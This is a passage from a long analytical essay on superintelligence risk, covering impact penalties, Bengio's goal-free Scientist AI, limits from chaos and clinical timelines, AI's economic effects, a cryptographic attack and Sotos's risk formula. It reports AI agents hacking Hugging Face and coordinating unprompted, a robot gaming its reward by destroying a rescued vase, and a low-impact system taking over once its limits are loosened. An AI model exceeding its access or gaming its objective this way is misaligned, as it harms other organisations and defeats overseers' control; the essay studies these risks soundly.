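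The proof is useful, but the hardest part still depends on training. Nayebi accepts that a system would have to learn accurate versions of these goals and apply them correctly in new situations. Waiting for approval protects people only if they can tell a good proposal from a bad one, which would be difficult if the proposal came from a superintelligence. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether a hacked AI will ever break the rules.

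In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati adapt the penalty to agents based on language models and adjust its weight as mistakes are discovered. They consider their method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

Developers currently take a simpler approach to side effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that show an agent whether a tool can only read information or might destroy something, and software that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. These measures are much more practical than Armstrong and Levinstein's method, which relies on billions of facts about the world. But they depend on somebody knowing beforehand which actions are dangerous, and Armstrong and Levinstein developed their method because they doubted that anyone could list every dangerous action.

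### When doing nothing is a large choice

All these penalties treat inaction as the safe choice, but designers must decide what counts as inaction. Turner and colleagues discuss a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. If R compares the present with a world in which the robot never acted, the intact vase counts as an impact for as long as it exists. The robot can therefore do best by rescuing the vase, collecting its reward and then destroying the vase. A medical system might have the same reason to cure a patient and then make sure that the patient died when they would have died without treatment.

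To prevent this, Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The robot then has no reason to destroy the vase. But if it accidentally starts a fire, putting the fire out counts as an impact, because the fire would keep burning if the robot did nothing.

Inaction also has larger effects as people come to depend on a system. An AI that ran a country's electricity supply could cause a disaster by stopping. Measuring the AI's effects against a world in which nobody had switched it on would help at first, since people would have run the grid some other way. After twenty years, though, nobody could say with much confidence what that world would have been like.

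A powerful system that can prevent a disaster has some steering power even if it chooses not to use it. If it detected an approaching asteroid before anyone else did, its silence would determine what happened to civilisation, but its R would be zero. A rule that it should always warn people would fix this case, but designers would then be back to writing rules one at a time.

### Predicting without wanting anything

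A system with no goals wouldn't need a penalty to stop it from pursuing them too far. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks companies could build such a system but are currently doing the opposite. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), written after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, he explains that today's leading models first learn to imitate text by people who had goals. Companies then train the models by trial and error to use tools, finish tasks and please the people who rate them. A model trained this way behaves as if it is pursuing whatever its training rewarded.

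Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an alternative called Scientist AI. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, "affordances" (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by giving probabilities.

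Scientist AI would have two parts. One would produce theories to explain the available data and give each theory a probability based on how simple it was and how well it fitted the data. The other would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, with more weight on the more probable theories. If two theories were equally probable, and one gave an 80% chance that a new drug would kill a patient while the other gave a 0% chance, Scientist AI would answer 40%. A system that settled on a single theory might choose the second and report no danger.

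Scientist AI would also distinguish between somebody having written a sentence and the sentence being true. An ordinary language model learns to produce the kinds of things people write, including lies and threats. Scientist AI would instead treat a threat as evidence about the person who made it, so it could understand scheming without learning to do it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a formal argument. Training would use a fixed dataset and never reward a prediction for what happened after people used it. The system could predict that a warning would cause a panic, but nothing in its training would have made it favor panic over calm.

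Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, so they prove a limit on how likely that is. They group possible predictors by how well they would do in training, then take the group where dangerous ones make up the largest share before training begins. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most that share multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase it. For example, if no group had more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training could make them at most a thousand times as common, the chance would be at most one in a million.

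Those figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured either one for a real system. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be rare because causing a catastrophe would usually take many errors that all pointed the same way. This is reasonable if the errors are independent, but a single fault inside a neural network can distort many answers at once, so errors that point the same way may be much more likely than they seem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might contain beliefs it can't express in words, and that their methods might not reveal them.

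The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, agents that people build with the predictor, or several predictors interacting. There isn't yet a finished system to test. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to estimate whether the actions of other AI systems would cause harm and to block the riskiest. The plan is promising, but Scientist AI is not proof that anyone can build a superintelligence without goals.

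### Tools and services instead of agents

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A chess program can be extremely intelligent at only one thing, and a chatbot can be general but need a person to direct it. Aguirre thinks people can safely develop very capable "Tool AI" as long as no system combines all three properties at a high level.

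This is sensible advice about AI in general, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires both intelligence and generality, so designers could remove only its autonomy. A system with less generality would be what Sotos calls a savant. Aguirre doesn't claim that removing autonomy would make a superintelligence safe, and argues that people shouldn't build one until they know how to do so safely.

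The engineer Eric Drexler is more optimistic, because he doesn't think advanced AI has to be a single mind. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he describes intelligence as a resource for solving problems. One AI system designs proteins, another proves theorems, and people can copy, combine and update these systems. Together the systems might be able to do everything a superintelligence could, including research to develop better systems, without any one of them having plans for the world.

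Drexler also separates learning from doing. Developers can train a system, test it and then use it without letting it learn anything further. Improving AI then becomes a series of tasks that people assign and check, and no system has to improve itself. It is natural to imagine an AI that changes itself while it works, because people learn and act at the same time.

A pool of services fits Bostrom's definition awkwardly, since he describes an intellect and the pool might not be one. But if it could outperform people at nearly everything, it would raise the same practical questions and probably have a very large impact. It might lack steering power of its own, since people would choose the tasks and decide how to combine the results.

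OpenAI's agents weaken this argument somewhat because they worked together without anyone telling them to. Drexler saw no sign that AI systems would merge into a single entity, and in one sense they still haven't, but dividing work among many systems doesn't keep them independent if they can communicate and have similar goals. His proposal is safer when each service has a narrow job and no goals that depend on what the others are doing.

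### Answers as a means of action

A system that only answers questions still affects the world through people who use the answers. Armstrong and Levinstein allow designers to leave the content of a message out of R, the penalty for the system's effects, so that the system can say something useful. The penalty still blocks its other ways of influencing the world, but they warn that the message itself can be very dangerous.

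Building a system without goals removes one danger, that it will choose its answers to bring about a particular outcome. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a goal of accuracy could cause trouble, because a system that aimed to be right in the long run might try to make the world more predictable. They plan to avoid this by training Scientist AI only to explain a fixed set of data, so that it gains nothing if its predictions come true.

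Even an honest prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose everyone trusts an AI's forecast of whether a bank will fail. If it gives a 95% chance of failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. If it gives a 5% chance, they leave their money in and the bank probably survives. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the system can't choose between them on accuracy alone, and its choice will probably determine whether the bank fails.

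The 2025 plan for Scientist AI includes asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That question has only one correct answer, but it may be the wrong question for someone about to publish the forecast. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that where several forecasts would come true, a separate program should choose among them using criteria that people can inspect. This is better than leaving the choice to chance or to something hidden inside the network, but a choice still has to be made, and whoever writes the criteria will have some power over the bank.

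Asking for plans is riskier than asking for forecasts. Someone might ask which of a thousand plans is most likely to make a company the largest in the world. Since power helps with almost any goal (instrumental convergence), the most promising plan may well involve gaining a great deal of it in ways the person hasn't considered. The system could recommend such a plan without wanting power itself, because power would serve the company's goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm an answer might do, and withholding the answer if the risk is too high.

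People can judge some kinds of answer much better than others. Engineers can check a bridge design before they build it. A plan for reorganising an economy would be much harder to check, and people might stop checking such plans if earlier ones had worked well.

### Reasons to add agency

Even if a superintelligence can be built without goals, someone might give it some. Bengio and colleagues note that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. The predictor would supply the intelligence, and the user would supply the goals and the means of acting. Scientist AI may therefore be much safer than an agent only if its user wants it to stay a predictor.

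Companies have reason to want agents because, according to Aguirre, they hope to replace workers as well as help them, and to capture a large part of the $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year. A system that waits for a person to read each answer can't work faster than the person reads. Drexler argues that agents add surprisingly little value, because other ways of organising AI are just as capable and easier to manage. He may be right about what is technically possible, but leading companies have chosen to train their models as agents.

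A government could try to limit the agency of AI systems. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring a system's agency and setting limits according to the risk, including absolute limits to prevent harm to society as a whole. Such limits would be easier to defend if systems that stayed within them could do most of what customers wanted. Nobody will know whether they can until projects like Scientist AI have produced something to compare with agents.

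A low-impact AI would be even easier to change, since its owners would only have to lower μ, and they would be tempted to whenever it refused a profitable job. If no setting was safe, as when the modest act has an R of 60, the system would keep refusing as they lowered μ, then take over the first time it accepted a job.

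## How much extra effect extra intelligence brings

If a low-impact superintelligence lost its limits, the damage would depend on how much it could do without them. A mind far more capable than another may have only slightly more effect, because some events are impossible to predict and some results take time and materials that thinking can't replace. Many people nevertheless assume a superintelligence could do almost anything. The Swedish records of chief executives and politicians don't settle how much more it could do, since they include nobody far beyond the human range. Mathematics and physics set firmer limits, and AI now provides a record of what happens when ability rises very quickly.

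### Limits on prediction

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. For such a mind "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that no real mind could come close to this, because much of the world is chaotic.

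A system is chaotic if small errors in what someone knows about it grow exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, then:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/d)

A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size L, so the length of a useful forecast is:

useful days = d × log₂(L / starting error)

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the starting error then extends the forecast by two days. Making it a thousand times smaller adds about 20 days, and a million times smaller adds about 40. Gaining another 40 days would require improving the measurements by a factor of a million again. Heninger and Johnson note that weather simulations currently do worse than a guess based on past weather after about ten days.

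Even a perfect reasoner with perfect instruments would soon lose track of a pinball. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks. Some error is unavoidable because quantum physics doesn't allow anyone to know the ball's position and speed exactly.

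Ganguly (2025) treats this kind of finite horizon as one of two basic limits on any AI. The other is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent set of rules capable of arithmetic can settle every mathematical question.

Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Anyone with old weather records can estimate how many days it will rain in London next July, though nobody can say which days. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be much better than people at finding patterns of this kind. But in some chaotic systems, even the averages change unpredictably.

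The argument from chaos shows that a superintelligence couldn't know everything, but not that it couldn't overpower people. Humans can't predict next month's weather, yet they dominate chimpanzees. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that if chaos made large plans impossible, humans couldn't carry them out either. Chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. Nothing suggests that they have, and scientists keep finding more.

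An agent can also avoid chaos. Heninger says that people who want to improve at pinball often try to avoid the chaotic parts of the game and work on the parts they can control. One reader of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that its calculation describes a ball bouncing with nobody playing, so it doesn't show how good a player could become. Sometimes an agent can remove the chaos. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically if left alone, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

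Correcting mistakes along the way helps even more. In the example where errors double every two days, an agent that takes a new measurement and adjusts its course every two days never lets an error more than double. It can pursue a plan for years using forecasts that are good for less than a week. Ships cross oceans this way, leaving port without a reliable forecast for the whole voyage.

A system can correct its mistakes only if it can keep observing the world and acting on it. One that writes a single plan and then stops can't adjust anything, so chaos limits it more than it limits an agent. If the people following the plan come back for new advice whenever something goes wrong, the system regains much of its lost effectiveness and also gains more influence over them. In a chaotic world, a little extra access may therefore increase a system's effect more than a great deal of extra intelligence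 would.

Chaos might also protect people from manipulation. Heninger and Johnson's *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) finds both chaotic and predictable processes in people at every scale from molecules to societies. They think a superintelligence would find it harder to control someone whose reactions it couldn't foresee. This is probably true of precise control over many years. But a swindler can succeed by noticing what a victim says now and responding well, without knowing what the victim will say next month.

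People can deliberately act unpredictably, and in some contests this cancels any advantage in intelligence. If someone plays rock, paper, scissors by rolling a die, even the best possible opponent will on average win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third. Guards who choose their patrol routes at random get some of the same protection. But few conflicts are as evenly balanced as rock, paper, scissors, and an opponent who couldn't guess the guards' route might still bribe them.

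### Limits of time and matter

Even when a superintelligence knows what to do, doing it may take years. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a good example because AI contributed so much to its discovery. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), says that AI identified the drug's target in the body and helped design the molecule.

*AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*, published by AJMC, reports that Insilico Medicine took only 18 months to identify its drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung disease, and 30 months to get from the start of the search to the end of the first small safety tests. In a later trial, 54 patients received the drug and 17 received a placebo. Among the 18 people who took 60 milligrams once a day, the amount of air they could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks. Insilico dosed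 the first patient in the final, much larger stage of testing in September 2026. The lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if things went well.

Suppose a superintelligence had found the same molecule in an afternoon. The early safety tests would still have taken about a year, the next trial 12 weeks, and the final stage three or four years. The 18 months saved would be at most about a quarter of the total time.

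A superintelligence could probably save more than this by choosing drugs that were less likely to fail, or by designing trials that gave clearer results with fewer patients. But it would still need trials, because it couldn't deduce from existing data whether rentosertib is safe and effective for thousands of people. That depends on details of their bodies that nobody has measured, and some side effects take months to appear.

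Rules also cause some of the delay. Regulators require proof that a drug works and doesn't do serious harm, and patients have to volunteer. A system trying to hurt people wouldn't need approval, so these rules slow cures more than they slow weapons. Physical limits would still apply to weapons, as in Sotos's smallpox example.

### Ability and effect in AI today

AI's abilities have recently grown much faster than its measurable effects. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof was found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after a computer had checked all 17 million lines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that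 its newest models also solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices.

The proof is one of the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics, but it has changed little outside the field so far. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and many had proved results that depended on it. The proof confirmed those results but gave engineers little that they couldn't already use.

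Programming is a better test, because programmers have adopted AI widely and software is useful to almost everyone. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared their output. Developers save their changes in bundles called commits, ask colleagues to review them through pull requests, and publish a finished version as a release.

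| What developers produced | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the commits figure includes agents that work alone on a remote computer. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues didn't estimate those agents' effect on releases, since the agents can't publish software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases. The number of lines of code is also a poor measure of progress, because a longer program isn't necessarily better.

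Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by "weak links". Several kinds of work go into a release, and people still do some of them at the old speed. How much this matters depends on how easily AI's work can replace human effort, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of one stage in their model looks like this:

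output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of AI-written code reaching the stage and H is the human effort available to handle it. Both start at 1, and the exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. The equal weights are illustrative. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and increasing A further can't raise it beyond that. But if AI also takes over the human part, so that A and H both double, output doubles too.

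The formula shows that an enormous improvement in one skill can have a small effect, but that this could change quickly. Measurements made while people still did all the reviewing would show a firm limit on the effect of better code. That limit would disappear once AI could review code well enough for people to stop checking it.

People would still have to want the software. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps from the middle of 2025 across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share of apps had hardly any users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover the good ones. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where AI could be saving a lot of money.

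*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, examined 30 million commits and found a similar gap. It estimates that AI writes 29% of the functions in Americans' Python code, and that this has raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

The effect of extra intelligence is hard to see in the economy as a whole. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, Americans outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4%. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 2.2% a year since 1947. Growth in the latest quarter was unusually strong, at an annual rate of 4.9%, but the first estimate was 3.6%, so a single quarter is weak evidence.

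### Whole projects

AI's performance on complete pieces of paid work has improved much more. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already done, such as designing products, making games and analysing data. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, and a few had taken more than 100. Human judges compared each AI's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

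Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model had scored 41.3% by November 2026, up from 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The gain was much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, where the score rose from 65.6% to 74.2%.

A small gain in ability can produce a large gain in finished projects. Suppose a project has 20 steps and the client rejects it if any of them is wrong. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of such projects, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36%, roughly three times as many. Extra intelligence has an increasing effect here, unlike in weather forecasting, because it makes the mistakes that ruin whole projects rarer.

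But AI can complete an acceptable project without yet affecting the world. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required physical labour, dealing with other people, or waiting for results to appear. This was sensible for a test because it made the projects easier to judge, but it also removed most of the obstacles that the rentosertib trials and the software releases ran into. If AI scored 100%, we would know that it could do this kind of work as well as professionals, but not how fast clients would start to use it.

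### An attack that took effect in a day

Reasoning can have a quick effect when nothing slow has to follow it. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. A digital signature proves that a message or website is genuine, and HAWK's designers intended theirs to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) had chosen HAWK as one of nine finalists only that May, after 18 months of evaluation. (NIST is the US agency that sets technical standards.)

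Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model found the attack. HAWK's security depends on a difficult problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could use. One copy of the model rejected the idea too early. A second copy found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

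The work took about 60 hours, $100,000 worth of computing and one human researcher, who wasn't an expert on lattices and mostly helped with organisation. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a single large server. The full-sized versions remained impractical to attack, but their keys would have had to be twice as long to be as secure as promised. Small keys were one of HAWK's main attractions, and its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

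Anthropic had told the designers privately in June, so the withdrawal was slightly less sudden than it looked. But a few days of reasoning undid a proposal that experts had examined for two years. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green emphasises that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone else, and Green doesn't regard the result as superintelligent.

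HAWK was broken quickly partly because anyone could test the attack by running it. In the same project, Claude also discovered a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, but that attack would take far too long to test by running it. Claude found it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month confirming it was correct. Human checking had become the slowest step, as it has in code review.

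Withdrawing HAWK also disrupted nothing, because nobody used it yet. NIST holds its competitions so that experts can find such faults before a system is adopted, and they have broken other candidates without AI, including one in an hour on a laptop. In HAWK's case, great ability produced a fast result but had little impact. If the same kind of weakness turned up in a system that banks relied on, the impact could be enormous, because an attacker could start at once while defenders would have to replace software all over the world.

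Green doubts that extra intelligence will help equally against every kind of cryptography. Ciphers such as AES scramble data in a deliberately messy way that leaves little structure to exploit. Digital signatures and other public-key methods depend on a handful of neat mathematical problems that relatively few people have studied, so Green expects AI to find more to exploit there. How much a superintelligence could do depends on what is left to discover in each area, which nobody can know beforehand.

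### Persuasion

Persuasion is another way for reasoning to have a quick effect, because it works through people who already have money, jobs and votes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far conversations with language models moved people's political opinions. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in the experiments, which covered 707 political issues and 19 models.

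Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect, a slow, logarithmic gain like that in weather forecasting. Training a model specifically to persuade helped much more, increasing its effect by up to 51%, and telling it which tactics to use increased it by up to 27%. These methods worked largely by getting the model to make more factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate.

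In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment before real elections. Among about 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

Shifts of this size could decide a close election if they lasted and enough people had the conversations. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and most voters never would. The experiments measured opinions, which are easier to change than behaviour. They provide no evidence that current AI can make people act against their own interests, and they don't show whether a much more intelligent system could.

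### Delay or a lasting gap

None of these systems is a superintelligence. Fable 5.2 fell short of a professional on nearly six in ten of the freelance projects, and Green compares working with today's models to wading in a pond where the ground suddenly drops away. AI's weaknesses therefore explain some of the gap between its best abilities and its effects. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense wouldn't have those weaknesses, since it would be better than people at reviewing code and judging what customers want, as well as at mathematics. It would still face clinical trials, equipment shortages and people who refused to trust it.

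People who expect intelligence to bring power can reasonably interpret the record as a sign that the effects are delayed. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and few companies can reorganise themselves that fast. Under the weak-link model, better AI could seem to change very little for a long time, and the effects could then arrive suddenly once AI can do the last few tasks holding everything up.

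People who think power comes mainly from institutions and technology see the same record as evidence of a lasting gap. Removing one bottleneck exposes another, and many of the later ones have little to do with intelligence. For example, a person has only so many hours a day to use apps, however good they are. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to take decades to adapt, so they would predict slow productivity growth.

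The other side would also predict this for the first few years. A better test is whether a more capable model closes the gap by itself, in organisations that haven't changed how they work. The coding data offer an early version of this test. Autocomplete tools raised the number of lines written by 228% and releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines by a further 741% and releases by a further 20%. The second increase in lines was more than three times the first, but the second increase in releases was only twice the first. This slightly favours a lasting gap, though two generations of tools are too few to establish a trend, and both left most of the reviewing to people.

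If the next generations of AI review and test code reliably, software releases should begin to rise about as fast as commits, and people should spend more time using the resulting software. US productivity growth should also stay well above its long-term rate of 2.2% for several years. If AI passes nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index and none of this happens, it will be hard to keep attributing the gap between AI's abilities and its effects to a delay.

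Sotos would probably pay more attention to HAWK than to any of these averages. An attacker needs only one important weakness and the means to exploit it, and the program that breaks the small version of HAWK works equally well for people who could never have written it. Slow economic effects are little comfort about deliberate harm, because an attacker can exploit a flaw the day it is found, even if a cure discovered that same day takes five years to reach patients.

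## What the distinction changes in judging and reducing risk

People of ordinary intelligence can already do enormous harm if they have the means, so a superintelligence would add to an existing danger. How much it would add affects what to work on first, because money spent on controlling a future superintelligence can't also pay for securing weapons. Sotos uses a short calculation to argue that concerns about superintelligence are "at most secondary, and possibly superfluous".

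### Sotos's calculation

Suppose that N actors are each able to end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same probability P of doing it in any given year. The chance that civilisation lasts y years is:

chance of survival = (1 − P)^(N × y)

Setting this to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, which is the number of years that civilisation has an even chance of lasting:

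median survival time = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In Sotos's imagined world, 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, and the median is 231 years. Sotos adds a superintelligence as one more actor with the same P, and the median falls by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and one more actor shortens it by less than seven hours.

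Almost all of this follows from assuming that a superintelligence is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos relaxes the assumption by counting a more dangerous actor as several ordinary ones, so a superintelligence 100 times as dangerous as a biologist would count as another 100 biologists. He calls such an addition "hardly a newsworthy event", but in the world with 3,000 biologists it would shorten civilisation's lifespan by about seven years.

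Sotos also considers a far more dangerous machine. In a 2008 survey, researchers who study existential risks gave 5% odds that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. Sotos raises this to 5% every year "to be generous", which makes the superintelligence 50,000 times as dangerous as one biologist. If S is its yearly probability of ending civilisation, the formula becomes:

median survival time = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P) + ln(1 − S))

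The table shows the results for S = 0.05 and different numbers of dangerous people.

| People able to end civilisation | Median without a superintelligence | Median with one | Superintelligence's share of the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years | 94% |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years | 63% |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 3.0 years | 22% |

The superintelligence is by far the main problem if there are 3,000 dangerous people, but it makes a bad situation only somewhat worse if there are 180,000. If the survey's own figure is spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, it would still cut the median in the first row by 36 years.

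The conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous humans already are. People and the superintelligence contribute equally to the risk when about 50,000 people can end civilisation. Sotos argues that the world is more likely to reach that number than to get software that would try to kill everyone, and that it will do so sooner. He may be right, but the formula can't support this forecast about the spread of dangerous knowledge.

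Sotos adds that a superintelligence can't bring "more risk than humans leave open". If 3,000 biologists together had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add only one percentage point. But if each biologist had a one-in-a-million chance per year, their combined chance over 20 years would be only 6%, and a superintelligence with S at 0.05 would raise the total to 66%. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low, but each biologist would have to be about 77 times as dangerous for their combined chance to reach 99%.

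Following his advice would also make superintelligence matter more. If it cut the number of dangerous people from 180,000 to 3,000, the median would rise from 3.9 years to 231 without a superintelligence, but only from 3.0 years to 13 with one. Sotos could reply that locking up germs and weapons would disarm the superintelligence too, which is true if it needs what people have locked up.

### What the calculation leaves out

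Sotos assumes that the actors don't affect one another, but one failed attack might lead governments to restrict everyone else, or teach the next attacker what to do differently. It is also unclear whether a superintelligence should count as one actor. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face as a group, and thousands of copies of a flawed system might all go wrong at once.

The calculation also treats P as fixed and known. A risk of 5% a year could mean that any superintelligence has that chance of ending civilisation every year, or that the system is equally likely to be completely safe or dangerous at 10% a year. The risk in the first year is the same in both cases, but in the second the median with 3,000 biologists is about 24 years instead of 13, because a safe system stays safe. If the second case is closer to the truth, much of the risk depends on how developers build the system, and work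 done before anyone switches it on is especially valuable.

The most serious omission is a superintelligence's effect on what everyone else can do, which could shift the median by far more than 28 days. If its advice doubled the number of people able to end civilisation from 3,000 to 6,000, the median would fall to 116 years, even though the system itself had attacked nobody. If it helped defenders halve each person's chance of success, the median would rise to 462 years.

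Sotos does expect software to make more people dangerous, but he attributes this to savants. He argues that savants must come before a superintelligence, because it has to include their skills. This order isn't guaranteed. The models whose help with biology most worries AI companies today are general ones, which have improved at biology, programming and mathematics together.

Sotos suggests that progress in AI could reduce the threat from superintelligence by making people so dangerous that superintelligence could add little further risk. This follows from the formula, but it wouldn't make anyone safer.

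### Danger from an obedient superintelligence

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that people worry too much about whether an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would escape human control. He thinks the basic problem is "the power conferred by the machines", whether people or machines end up using it.

Nielsen observes that nobody can neatly separate safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that greatly sped up science would probably make both kinds of discovery. It might find what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone. This is an extreme version of Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which also covers fatal technologies that are expensive and difficult to make. Nobody yet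 knows of such a recipe, and Nielsen accepts that he can't prove one exists.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doesn't expect this to protect people for long, because armed forces will want systems that withhold nothing and other users can remove the restrictions. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost a few hundred dollars.

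Some people would want that help. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to end the world. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and made large amounts of nerve gas, but its attacks killed dozens of people instead of millions. Sotos's N counts only people capable of ending civilisation. Nielsen fears that a superintelligence would give people who already intend to do so the competence they lack.

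Nielsen therefore regards alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as a subsidiary goal. A swimmer needs strong arms, but won't get to the Olympics by strengthening them alone. He thinks alignment research may even have increased the danger. Training ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers made it more polite, which helped to make it a hugely successful product and set off a race to build more powerful systems.

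Nielsen also argues that safety depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design. Safer matches aren't enough to prevent fires. Americans spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. Similarly, an obedient superintelligence would be much less dangerous in a world with good defences against new diseases.

Nielsen's definition of superintelligence makes part of this argument easier, because it requires the ability to act in the physical world as well as to reason. A mind that could only reason would confer less power, since its users would still have to build and test whatever it designed, which could take years, as it does with drugs. But the argument still holds in a weaker form. Misuse doesn't require the system to have goals, so a low-impact design or a predictor without goals would give little protection if people could freely act on its answers.

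Nielsen's claim that alignment needs little extra help is less convincing. He expects the market to supply alignment because customers want well-behaved products, and he advises people to work on governance and defence instead. But OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its agents under control, and they still broke into another company. Systems that behave well enough in ordinary use to satisfy customers may still behave badly when they can't succeed honestly.

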